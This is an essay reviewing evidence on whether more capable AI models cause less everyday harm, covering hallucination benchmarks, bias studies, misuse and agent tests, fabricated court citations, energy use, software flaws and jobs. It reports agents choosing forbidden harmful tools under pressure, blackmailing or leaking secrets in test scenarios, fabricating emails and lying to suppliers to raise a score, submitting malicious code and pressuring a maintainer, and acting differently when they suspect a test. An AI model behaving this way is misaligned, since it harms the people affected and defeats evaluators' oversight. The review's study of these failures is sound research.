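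In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a general method for comparing models' capability and safety. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on twelve capability tests into a single score and ranked the models by it. Then they ranked the same models by a safety test and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed, so the most capable models are the least safe.

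Two popular tests of "alignment" correlated strongly with capability: 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so these two were hardly distinguishable from capability tests. This worried Ren and colleagues, because a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as safety research. A supporter of acceleration could instead argue that if safety improves with capability, that is a reason to hurry. But both tests mostly measure whether an answer pleases the reader, and a false answer about a city rule can do that too. Tests that measure current harms more directly give much less uniform results.

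### Larger models remember more facts

The best evidence for the technology executives' position comes from tests of factual memory. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of published works and others fewer than 50. An automated system then looked up the title, authors, year, journal and identifier of almost 9,000 references. The score rose for each correct detail and fell for each one that contradicted the record. Made-up references closely resemble the fabricated court citations that some lawyers have filed.

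For 16 models from four open-weight families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the quality of the references followed a simple formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in the model, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Together, P and S explained 60% of the variation across the 16 models, and 74% to 94% of the variation within a single family.

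Smith and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because a model has to store more facts than it has separate places for, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. A larger model has more room, which reduces the interference, and a fact that appears often in the training text leaves a stronger trace. Their data fit this account but don't prove it.

In the steep part of the curve, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four families, while a tenfold increase in the amount of literature on a topic raised it by only about 0.08. A model ten times larger can therefore make up for a topic being several hundred times more obscure. This helps the shopkeeper, whose city rule probably appears in very few documents, but giving the chatbot the rule to read would help her faster.

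The prompt in this study required ten references and allowed no commentary, so a model that could recall only three had no good way to indicate this. The results therefore measure models' knowledge, but not how models respond when they lack it.

### Why models guess

The 2024 *Nature* paper *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. The later models got more answers right. But they tended to give plausible wrong answers to hard questions, which the early models had often avoided, and people who checked the answers often missed the mistakes.

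*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, offers an explanation. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out if they rarely appeared in its training data, but it can still decline to answer. The paper argues that models guess instead because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know", and developers train models to do well on such tests.

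The proposed fix is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, a guess that is right with probability p earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above k/(1 + k). A model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is one point, and more than 90% sure if the penalty is nine points. The right penalty depends on the use. It should be higher for questions about city rules, where a wrong answer can lead to a fine, than for a pub quiz.

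On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The later GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly but gave about a third as many false answers. The pattern Zhou and colleagues observed evidently came from how companies were training models at the time, and doesn't have to happen as models grow.

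### The newest hallucination results

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the most useful current test of both knowledge and guessing. The paper *AA-Omniscience (2025)* introduced the test, which penalises wrong guesses and lets a model decline to answer. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. A revised version came out in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

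The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It leaves out every question that the model got right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the results page of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to 22% of all the questions. Its hallucination rate is 69%, because that rate counts wrong answers only as a share of the 32% of questions it didn't get right. Someone who saw only the hallucination rate might think that most of the model's answers were false.

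Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released a month later, has a hallucination rate of 4%, meaning that it gave false answers to 4% of the questions it didn't get right. Fewer than 4% of its responses overall were therefore false. Argon declines far more often when it lacks the answer, though it isn't the more knowledgeable model.

A model that declines more questions can also give fewer right answers. Tom's Hardware France's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* gives results from the older version of the test, in which Argon got 51% right with a hallucination rate of 15%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a rate of 51%. On 1,000 questions, Argon would give 510 right answers and about 74 wrong ones, and Astra would give 630 right and about 189 wrong. Switching from Astra to Argon would mean losing 120 right answers and avoiding about 115 wrong ones. Argon is the better choice if a wrong answer does at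 least slightly more harm than a right answer does good. That is surely true for legal advice, but it may not be when someone is looking for ideas for a novel.

This rate is only loosely tied to capability, as the table below shows by comparing each model with its predecessor on the older version of the test. The later model in every row was more capable.

| Company | Earlier model and rate | Later model and rate |
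|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88% | Gemini 3 Pro, 88% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 88% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 50% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 50% | Gemini 4 Argon, 15% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, 36% | Claude Opus 5, 50% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 64% | Claude Fable 5.1, 73% |

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports the first of these comparisons, in which Google's model had more factual knowledge than before but guessed just as much. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports the 38-point fall for the next model. Anthropic's models changed in the opposite direction over the following months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answered more often than its predecessor when it was uncertain.

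Full figures are available for the Fable models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1. The hallucination rates imply that wrong answers also rose, from 22.0% of all questions to 23.8%. A business that upgraded its chatbot from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would have had about 8% more false answers if its customers' questions resembled the test.

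There is also good evidence that more capable models fail less often. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, led both the hallucination test and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. Its net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong. A year earlier, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to give a correct answer. The improvement is probably larger than these figures suggest, because the revised test left out questions that had become too easy.

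Carbon's lead on both the Intelligence Index and hallucination rate is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the hallucination rate makes up 5% of the index. Carbon scored ten points higher than Fable 5.1 on the index, and about three of those points came from hallucinating less. It led Claude Opus 5.5 by one point, which the hallucination component could easily account for. Using the index to show that capable models hallucinate less therefore partly compares the hallucination rate with itself.

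The lowest hallucination rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the page for the older test, was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that knows very little can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines to answer nearly everything it doesn't know.

Accuracy on the test does rise with capability. Artificial Analysis (2026) observed in June that accuracy was strongly related to size among open-weight models, which agrees with Smith and colleagues. Faster progress should therefore make models more accurate, but the number of false answers also depends on how developers train them to handle uncertainty. Huang was right that companies can use new capability to check certainty, and Google seems to have done so. The results are also strong evidence against AI Now's description of hallucination as "intractable", but they don't show that a company has to wait for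 its next model to reduce it.

### Overt and covert bias

Bias tests need a different design because a single answer can look reasonable and still be part of a biased pattern. Researchers usually change one detail about a person, keep everything else the same, and compare the answers.

In the 2024 *Nature* paper *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested how dialect affects models' judgments of people. They gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and the other in standard American English, and asked about the writer of each without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical criminal trial where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted speakers of African American English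 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard American English 62.1% of the time.

When Hofmann and colleagues asked models about Black people directly, the answers were much more positive than when they tested for prejudice about dialect. Larger models showed less overt prejudice than smaller ones but more covert prejudice about dialect. Training on human feedback also improved what models said about race but did not remove the dialect prejudice. A developer who tested only for overt prejudice would have concluded that larger models were less biased. Covert prejudice matters more to job applicants screened by software, since employers rarely ask a model for its opinion of Black people but do ask it to assess applicants' writing.

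In 2025, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found the same gap in eight models, which did well on standard bias tests but still formed stereotyped associations about race, gender, religion and health. The same year, Minh Duc Bui and colleagues, including Hofmann, found that models associated speakers of German dialects with negative traits. Naming the dialect produced more bias than showing the models text written in it, so overt prejudice hadn't disappeared. Developers may have trained it away mainly for the groups they thought to test.

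None of these studies includes the models of late 2026, and no good series of results covers them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, notes that the standardised data needed to track fairness over time does not exist. It adds that improving one quality can worsen another, and that in some research gains in privacy reduced fairness. Bias may have fallen a great deal since 2024, but of the harms considered here, it is the one with the least evidence that better models fail less.

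### Harmful requests

A more capable model could be better at both recognising harmful requests and carrying them out. Misuse tests capture both effects, and the scoring method can determine the result.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, re-ran several safety tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, AgentHarm, gives a model tools and a harmful multi-step task, and measures how much of the task it completes. Of the 18 models compared on three tests, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, scoring 0.89 out of 1, but it was also nearly the weakest on a test of graduate-level science. AgentHarm counts a model as safe if it tries to do the harmful task and fails, so some of Llama's score may reflect incompetence. Mistral-Large and Mixtral-8x22B, which were also well behind the frontier, were the least safe, at 0.24.

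The tests also gave conflicting results. Llama-3.1-8B ranked near the bottom on InjecAgent, which measures whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. On R-Judge, which tests whether models recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work, always answering "unsafe" would have beaten five models on the main score. A company could truthfully advertise its model as safe on one of these tests even if the model did badly on another.

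Wang and colleagues then tested models on a separate set of forbidden requests, disguised with three published methods for getting around a model's safeguards. The correlation between capability and refusing these requests was 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among an expanded group of 41. Among models from the same company, it averaged 0.26. This is weak evidence that more capable models refuse more often, because the correlation was positive for some companies and negative for others, and each company contributed few models.

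Which company made the model mattered more than how capable the model was. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues still found large differences between companies in how often their models gave in. The effect size was 0.57, on a scale where 0 means the company makes no difference and 1 means it accounts for all the variation in rank. This doesn't prove that safety training was the cause, since knowledge tests may miss some of the skills that matter for agents. But we would expect this result if refusing harmful requests depended mostly on how much effort a company put into it.

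### How agents behave

Agents can do harm that a chatbot can't, because they send emails, delete files and spend money. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) was designed to measure whether models would choose to do something harmful, separately from whether they could. Each of its 5,874 scenarios gives an agent a job and two tools that would both complete it, one safe and one harmful, and warns the agent not to use the harmful one. The safe tool then keeps returning errors while the pressure on the agent grows, for example through a deadline or a shortage of money.

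Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the harmful tool in 79% of cases. OpenAI's o4-mini used it in 15.8%, but this rose to 59.3% when the experimenters gave the tool a harmless-sounding name and left the warning unchanged. The model had apparently been reacting more to the tool's name than to the described consequences. Sehwag and colleagues concluded that general capability was largely independent of the tendency to choose the harmful tool. The scenarios concern dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, which are far from everyday office work, but cutting a corner when the proper method fails is a very common fault.

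Wang and colleagues got a similar result with fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Among the original 21 models, more capable ones did somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good conduct. The correlation shrank to −0.16 when the group grew to 40 models, and averaged −0.14 among models from the same company. These results suggest no dependable relation in either direction.

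Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a positive relation between capability and safety in *LPS-BENCH*. They gave 13 agents long office and computing tasks with simulated tools and judged every step. The user is malicious in some tasks and vague in others. For example, a vague user might ask the agent to buy theatre tickets for "the product leads" with "the card we used last time", and the agent should ask which people and which card before buying. The table shows how often agents that completed a determinate run stayed safe throughout, on average across seven kinds of work and in the vague tasks alone.

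| Models, older or smaller first | Safe runs, average | Safe runs when the request was vague |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4 Sonnet, 4.5 Sonnet | 35%, 55%, 79% | 3%, 3%, 6% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 34%, 68% | 15%, 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 17%, 61% | 1%, 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13%, 15% | 12%, 4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.1 70B | 3%, 5% | 1%, 0% |
| Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B | 5%, 6% | 4%, 3% |

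The newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were clearly safer than the older ones, which is the strongest result in favour of acceleration among these agent tests. But size made almost no difference in the bottom two rows, which compare larger and smaller models of the same generation. GPT-5.1 came out only three months after GPT-5 and doubled its score. Chen and colleagues think that safety training and better instruction-following both contributed. The pattern suggests the gain came from something companies did between releases, though that might still work only in a large model.

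The last column is less encouraging. Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted malicious users in about 96% of runs, but when an honest user was vague, it made an unsafe assumption 94% of the time. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, describes the same failure in other tests, where models made up a plausible value for a missing detail instead of asking. Developers have worked hard on preventing attacks, which embarrass them, and the results reflect this. A mistaken ticket booking is much less newsworthy, but most users are honest and vague. The models tested are now at least about a year old, and newer ones may well ask more often.

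A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee that a model won't deceive people deliberately, either. Gemini 4 Argon, with its 4% hallucination rate, came third in a test where each model runs a simulated vending-machine business and tries to finish with as much money as possible. *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день (2026)*, an article in the Russian technology press, reports that the testing firm Andon Labs found Argon had fabricated confirmation emails, lied to suppliers and refused refunds for faulty goods. In its published reasoning, Argon decided to ignore one customer's request because a refund would lower its final score. An agent like this might deliberately cheat the shopkeeper's customers even though it would rarely give her wrong information about a city rule.

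### Models that recognise a test

A similar incident involved real people in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running an exercise with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were switched off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

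The institute replayed the situation many times for its October 2026 analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often. When the researchers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance doesn't explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which looks like another case of later models failing less, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

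This makes the improvement hard to interpret. A newer model may attack less because it has better values, or because it suspects it is being watched. If it only suspects it is being watched, its failure rate would fall in the laboratory but not in real use. More capable models are likely to be better at spotting tests, so the problem gets worse as acceleration increases capability. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi noted that Google's own safety report on that model showed fewer hallucinations and excellent resistance to hidden instructions, but also much higher awareness of being tested, with mixed evidence on how much that awareness affected the results. He also complained that Google compared Argon with one older model on some measures and a different one on others, so that Argon always came out ahead.

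Limited ability can also make a model look safer than it is. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

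When a model is harmless because it is bad at a harmful task, making it more capable removes that protection. METR was considering catastrophes, but the same mechanism applies to present-day harms such as fraud and hacking, and it may have contributed to Llama-3.1-8B's high score on AgentHarm. Greater capability has the opposite effect on false answers about city rules, because incompetence causes that harm.

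### Capability, safety training and damage

Companies release capability improvements and safety training together. Each new model has more computing power, better data, new instructions about when to refuse and new attempts to fix earlier problems, so if it fails less often than the old one, comparing the two can't isolate the cause. Separating the effect of capability would require a pair of models with the same safety training and different capability, or the reverse. The Llama and Qwen pairs come fairly close to the first kind, and o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini are a rough example of the second. Both comparisons suggest that how a company trains a model greatly affects conduct and guessing. However, there are only two or three pairs, and the Llama and Qwen models may have been too weak for extra size to help.

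Slowing frontier development prolongs everyday errors only if greater capability is what reduces them. If better safety training reduces them, a company can apply it to the models it already sells.

Tests also keep the task fixed, whereas people give better models harder work. Albayaydh and colleagues found that failures increase more than proportionally with task length. Longer tasks can cancel out an improvement in reliability. For example, an agent that makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps will make at least one in about 39% of 50-step tasks, if the mistakes are independent. If a new model halves the error rate but its owner gives it 100-step tasks, it will still make a serious mistake in about 39% of them. The new model would do better on a fixed test, but each failed task might now be harder to put right.

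Whether a false answer causes harm also depends on whether someone catches it. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are false and its users check half of them carefully enough to notice. Then 5% of all answers are false and go unnoticed. If a better model halves the rate of false answers to 5%, but users trust it more and check only one in ten, 4.5% of all answers are still false and unnoticed, so the harm hardly changes. Zhou and colleagues found that people overlooked many errors even when asked to look for them, and busy users whose chatbot has been right all year are unlikely to do better.

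## Records of harm from AI in use

Researchers need records of AI in use, not just tests, to find out whether harm has fallen. Four kinds of record go back far enough to compare with recent progress in AI: court filings with fabricated citations, electricity use, software flaws and employment.

### What incident records leave out

The AI Incident Database, the best-known general record, collects news reports of harm involving AI. According to Stanford HAI's AI Index, it gained 233 incidents in 2024, up 56% from 2023, and 362 in 2025. But more harms get reported when AI gets more attention, and journalists wrote far more about AI in 2025 than in 2023. The database also doesn't count how often people used AI. If use tripled in 2025, the 55% rise in incidents that year would mean incidents per use fell by almost half.

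Records of harm from AI in use include few harms that victims are unaware of, such as wrongful rejection by hiring software. The recorded incidents also vary greatly in seriousness, so a year with more of them isn't necessarily worse.

Court records are better, because a cited case either exists or doesn't, and the opposing lawyer has a reason to look it up. Even so, counts of much the same thing differ. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares three June 2026 counts of US cases: 1,058 in a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, 889 on the legal research service Lexis and 797 on its rival Westlaw. All three miss any fake citation that nobody caught, or that the court never mentioned in writing.

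### Fabricated citations in court

In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. The case is an early entry in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He says it covers decisions where a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, along with a few cases of suspected AI use that he includes at his discretion. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) cautions that the details of how he collects cases are not public.

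Models almost certainly fail less often than they used to. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis that reran the original prompts for 50 widely cited quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models rarely or never invented references. Meanwhile, use has grown. In a survey cited in Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026), 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

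The number of new cases rose steeply and may now be falling. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives Charlotin's count as 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Of these, 462 came in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Those 1,390 cases still exceed the 944 from all earlier years. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) accurately reported that the first half of 2026 had brought more US cases than all of 2025, although the worldwide quarterly count had already begun to fall.

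The drop is less certain than it looks, because cases enter the database late. By Robert's figures, courts had issued 1,406 of these decisions by the end of March. At the second quarter's average pace, they would have issued about 225 more by 17 May, for a total of roughly 1,630. But the database had only 1,455 cases on that date, so about 175 were still missing. Only 86 late additions would bring the third quarter up to the first quarter's present count. The fourth-quarter figure is too incomplete to use.

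Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. Robert also reports Charlotin's view that hallucinations are mostly a technical problem and that there aren't many cases, all things considered. Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a similar list for the United Kingdom, once expected the technology to solve the problem too. In February 2025 he knew of two or three British cases. By October 2026 his list had 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed entries, and he admits in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) that he was wrong.

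Punishment is another possible cause. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) recounts a trademark case in which a lawyer kept filing fake citations after several warnings. In February 2026 the judge decided the whole case against his client, and in October she ordered him to pay almost $39,000. Lawyers who read about such cases have a good reason to check their citations whichever model they use. The lawyer in the trademark case had filed his first false brief in June 2025, eight months before the judge decided the case, so some of the 2026 cases must involve models from 2025.

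The mix of errors may be changing too. In the analysis that Legal Reader describes, 53% of errors were cases that didn't exist, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. A model that looks up every case will stop inventing them, but it can still misread a real decision, which is harder for a busy judge to notice. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports the worldwide fall in cases and a legal scholar's warning about these wider risks.

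Case counts also give every error equal weight. In October 2026, a US appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi federal judge whose restraining order contained a nonexistent decision, fabricated legislative text and statements from fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) says a law clerk had used an AI tool. A false citation in a judge's order can do far more damage than one in a brief, because people have to obey the order.

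### Fabricated references in research

Research papers offer a useful comparison because researchers can check every reference in a large sample without waiting for someone to complain. *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), a report in Polish from Spider's Web, describes a study in which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers from January 2023 to March 2026. The rate of papers with suspect references rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 15.4 in 2025 and 23 in the first quarter of 2026. Two experts examined 400 of the suspect references and confirmed that about 86% were fictitious.

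*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) found a similar rise in a larger audit of 111 million references, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 were hallucinated in 2025 alone. Hallucinated references were especially common in fields that took up AI quickly and in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance. This makes AI a likely cause of most of the increase, though people also made up and garbled references before chatbots existed.

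These results can be consistent with the finding that new models have almost stopped inventing references, because a paper that came out in early 2026 may have spent a year in writing and review, and its authors may have used a free or outdated model. According to UA.News, Topaz told *Nature* that wider use of language models, including older ones, probably explains the increase. If so, the number should fall as the new models spread, and an audit of papers from 2027 would be a good test.

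A few careless authors also cause much of the harm. More than a third of the suspect references that Topaz's team found were in just 27 papers, each of which had at least five. A journal that ran every bibliography through an automatic checker would catch many of these references, whichever model the authors had used.

### Energy per prompt and in total

Electricity use is a harm of production, at least where it causes pollution, water use or higher bills for other people. It is also the clearest case in which the amount per use has fallen steeply while the total has grown. Google publishes the most detailed figures of any company. Its *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint* reports that the energy for a median text prompt in the Gemini app fell 33-fold in twelve months while the answers got better. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body,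 publishes figures for the whole industry. The table combines Google's figures with those in IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* and New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026).

| | Energy per use | Total electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Down 33-fold, May 2024 to May 2025 | Data centres up 27% in 2024 and almost 39% in 2025 |
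| World | Down at least tenfold a year per AI task | All data centres up 17% in 2025, AI-focused ones up 50% |

If energy per task fell tenfold while AI-focused data centres worldwide used 1.5 times as much electricity, they must have done about 15 times as much work. The IEA reports that major providers had about three times as many active users as a year earlier, so each user would account for about five times as much work. This fits the IEA's explanation that people increasingly use AI for video, long reasoning and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. The calculation is only approximate, since these data centres also train new models.

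Google's median text prompt is a poor guide to the total electricity its data centres use. The prompt takes 0.24 watt-hours, according to ITPro's *Google boasts that a single Gemini prompt uses roughly the same energy*. A billion such prompts a day for a year would use 0.09 terawatt-hours (TWh), or about 0.2% of the 42 TWh that Google's data centres used in 2025. At the efficiency of a year earlier, the same prompts would have used almost 3 TWh, or 7%. The efficiency gain saved that electricity if people would have sent those prompts anyway, but Google probably couldn't have afforded to answer so many at the old cost.

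Economists call this a rebound effect, where people use something more because it has become cheaper to run. It doesn't explain everything here, because Google's data centres also serve search, video and cloud customers, and the company's figures don't separate AI from the rest. Google also says its per-prompt comparison covers only that one year and may change with new models and habits.

Harm doesn't always rise in proportion to electricity use. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's emissions from electricity fell 3% in 2025, when it signed a record volume of clean-energy contracts. Its total emissions still rose 18%, largely because of chip and server manufacturing, and its water use rose 34%. The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double by 2035 but to remain about 2% of the global electricity sector's total. The damage to people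 who live beside a gas turbine doesn't depend on that global share.

Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports the IEA's November forecast that data-centre electricity use will double to 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI-optimised sites responsible for about 75% of the increase. Shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections are limiting growth. While these shortages last, a more efficient model mostly frees chips for other work, and the number of chips that companies can install and power determines total electricity use. Efficiency would reduce that total only if companies ran out of profitable uses for the spare capacity.

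### Software flaws

AI has made it much easier to find vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that attackers can use to break in. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 recorded by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

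The steady share suggests that the average flaw was no more likely to be exploited, but the total number exploited may still have risen. If 1.4% applies to both years, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026 and fewer than 700 of those from 2025. Attackers' own use of AI tools may account for part of that increase. But defenders also detect more attacks when they look harder, and a count of exploited flaws doesn't measure the damage, which could be one stolen password or a hospital shutdown.

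Many recorded flaws have sat in old code for years, and finding one is a benefit only if people fix it before anyone exploits it. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each month of discovering an old flaw on their own, which adds up to a 45% chance over five years. If a defender finds it first and every user installs a fix within a month, the risk almost disappears. But attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. If users take three months to install the fix, and attackers then have a 20% chance of success each month, the risk is 49%, slightly higher than if the flaw had been left alone.

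Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws found by its AI shows that repairs can fall far behind discovery. A critical review by VulnCheck, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. This figure probably understates the benefit, since maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and private reports don't alert attackers. Still, many maintainers are volunteers, and receiving thousands of reports doesn't give them more time to deal with them.

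There is a good case that AI will favour defenders in the end. They have the source code and can search it before release, and each flaw they fix is gone for every attacker. In July 2025, Google said its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers already knew about and were preparing to exploit. AI can also write the fixes. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 flaws the organisers had planted in real software, and fixed 43 of them.

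Large companies can already keep up with software flaws to some extent. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security. A more capable model that repairs code reliably would help smaller projects most, which is one of the better arguments for speeding up development. The argument would be stronger if AI developers gave defenders new models first, because a model that helps maintainers repair a program also helps criminals attack people who haven't updated it.

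### Jobs for young workers

Unlike harms caused by model failures, job loss can grow as models improve, because it results from their intended use. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can also do more of the work employers used to pay people for.

The most influential evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment in the highest-ranked occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6% among workers aged 22 to 25 and rose by 6% to 9% among older workers.

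A struggling firm might cut young staff for reasons unrelated to AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations within the same firm at the same time. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs still fell 13% in relative terms (16% in the paper's November 2025 version). The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and there was no similar decline where they mostly use it for assistance. This supports the idea that more capable AI can increase the harm, because a stronger model can replace a junior programmer whom a weaker one would only assist.

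Other researchers doubt that AI is the cause, or that the effect is large. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both changes began before most firms were making much use of language models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline remained when they left out technology firms. This weakens the second explanation, but other differences between exposed and unexposed jobs could still explain the decline.

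In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale University found no discernible disruption across the US labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet arrived, and part of that change had started before ChatGPT. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked official records to surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Their *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than about 2%.

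These findings conflict less than they seem to. If young workers in exposed jobs make up 3% of a workforce, a 16% fall in their employment lowers total employment by about half a percent, which a study of the whole market could easily miss. The Danish data also came from 2023 and 2024, when AI models were much weaker. Denmark's labour market differs from America's, so even newer Danish data would not settle the question.

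Studies from early 2026 found a similar pattern. *Labor market impacts of AI*, by Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. It did find tentative signs that young people were starting about 14% fewer jobs in exposed occupations, though the drop was barely statistically significant. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas likewise traced the fall in young workers' employment mainly to fewer of them finding jobs, and much less to layoffs. If that is right, layoff counts will miss most of the harm because they leave out people who were never hired.

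### Whether people check less as AI improves

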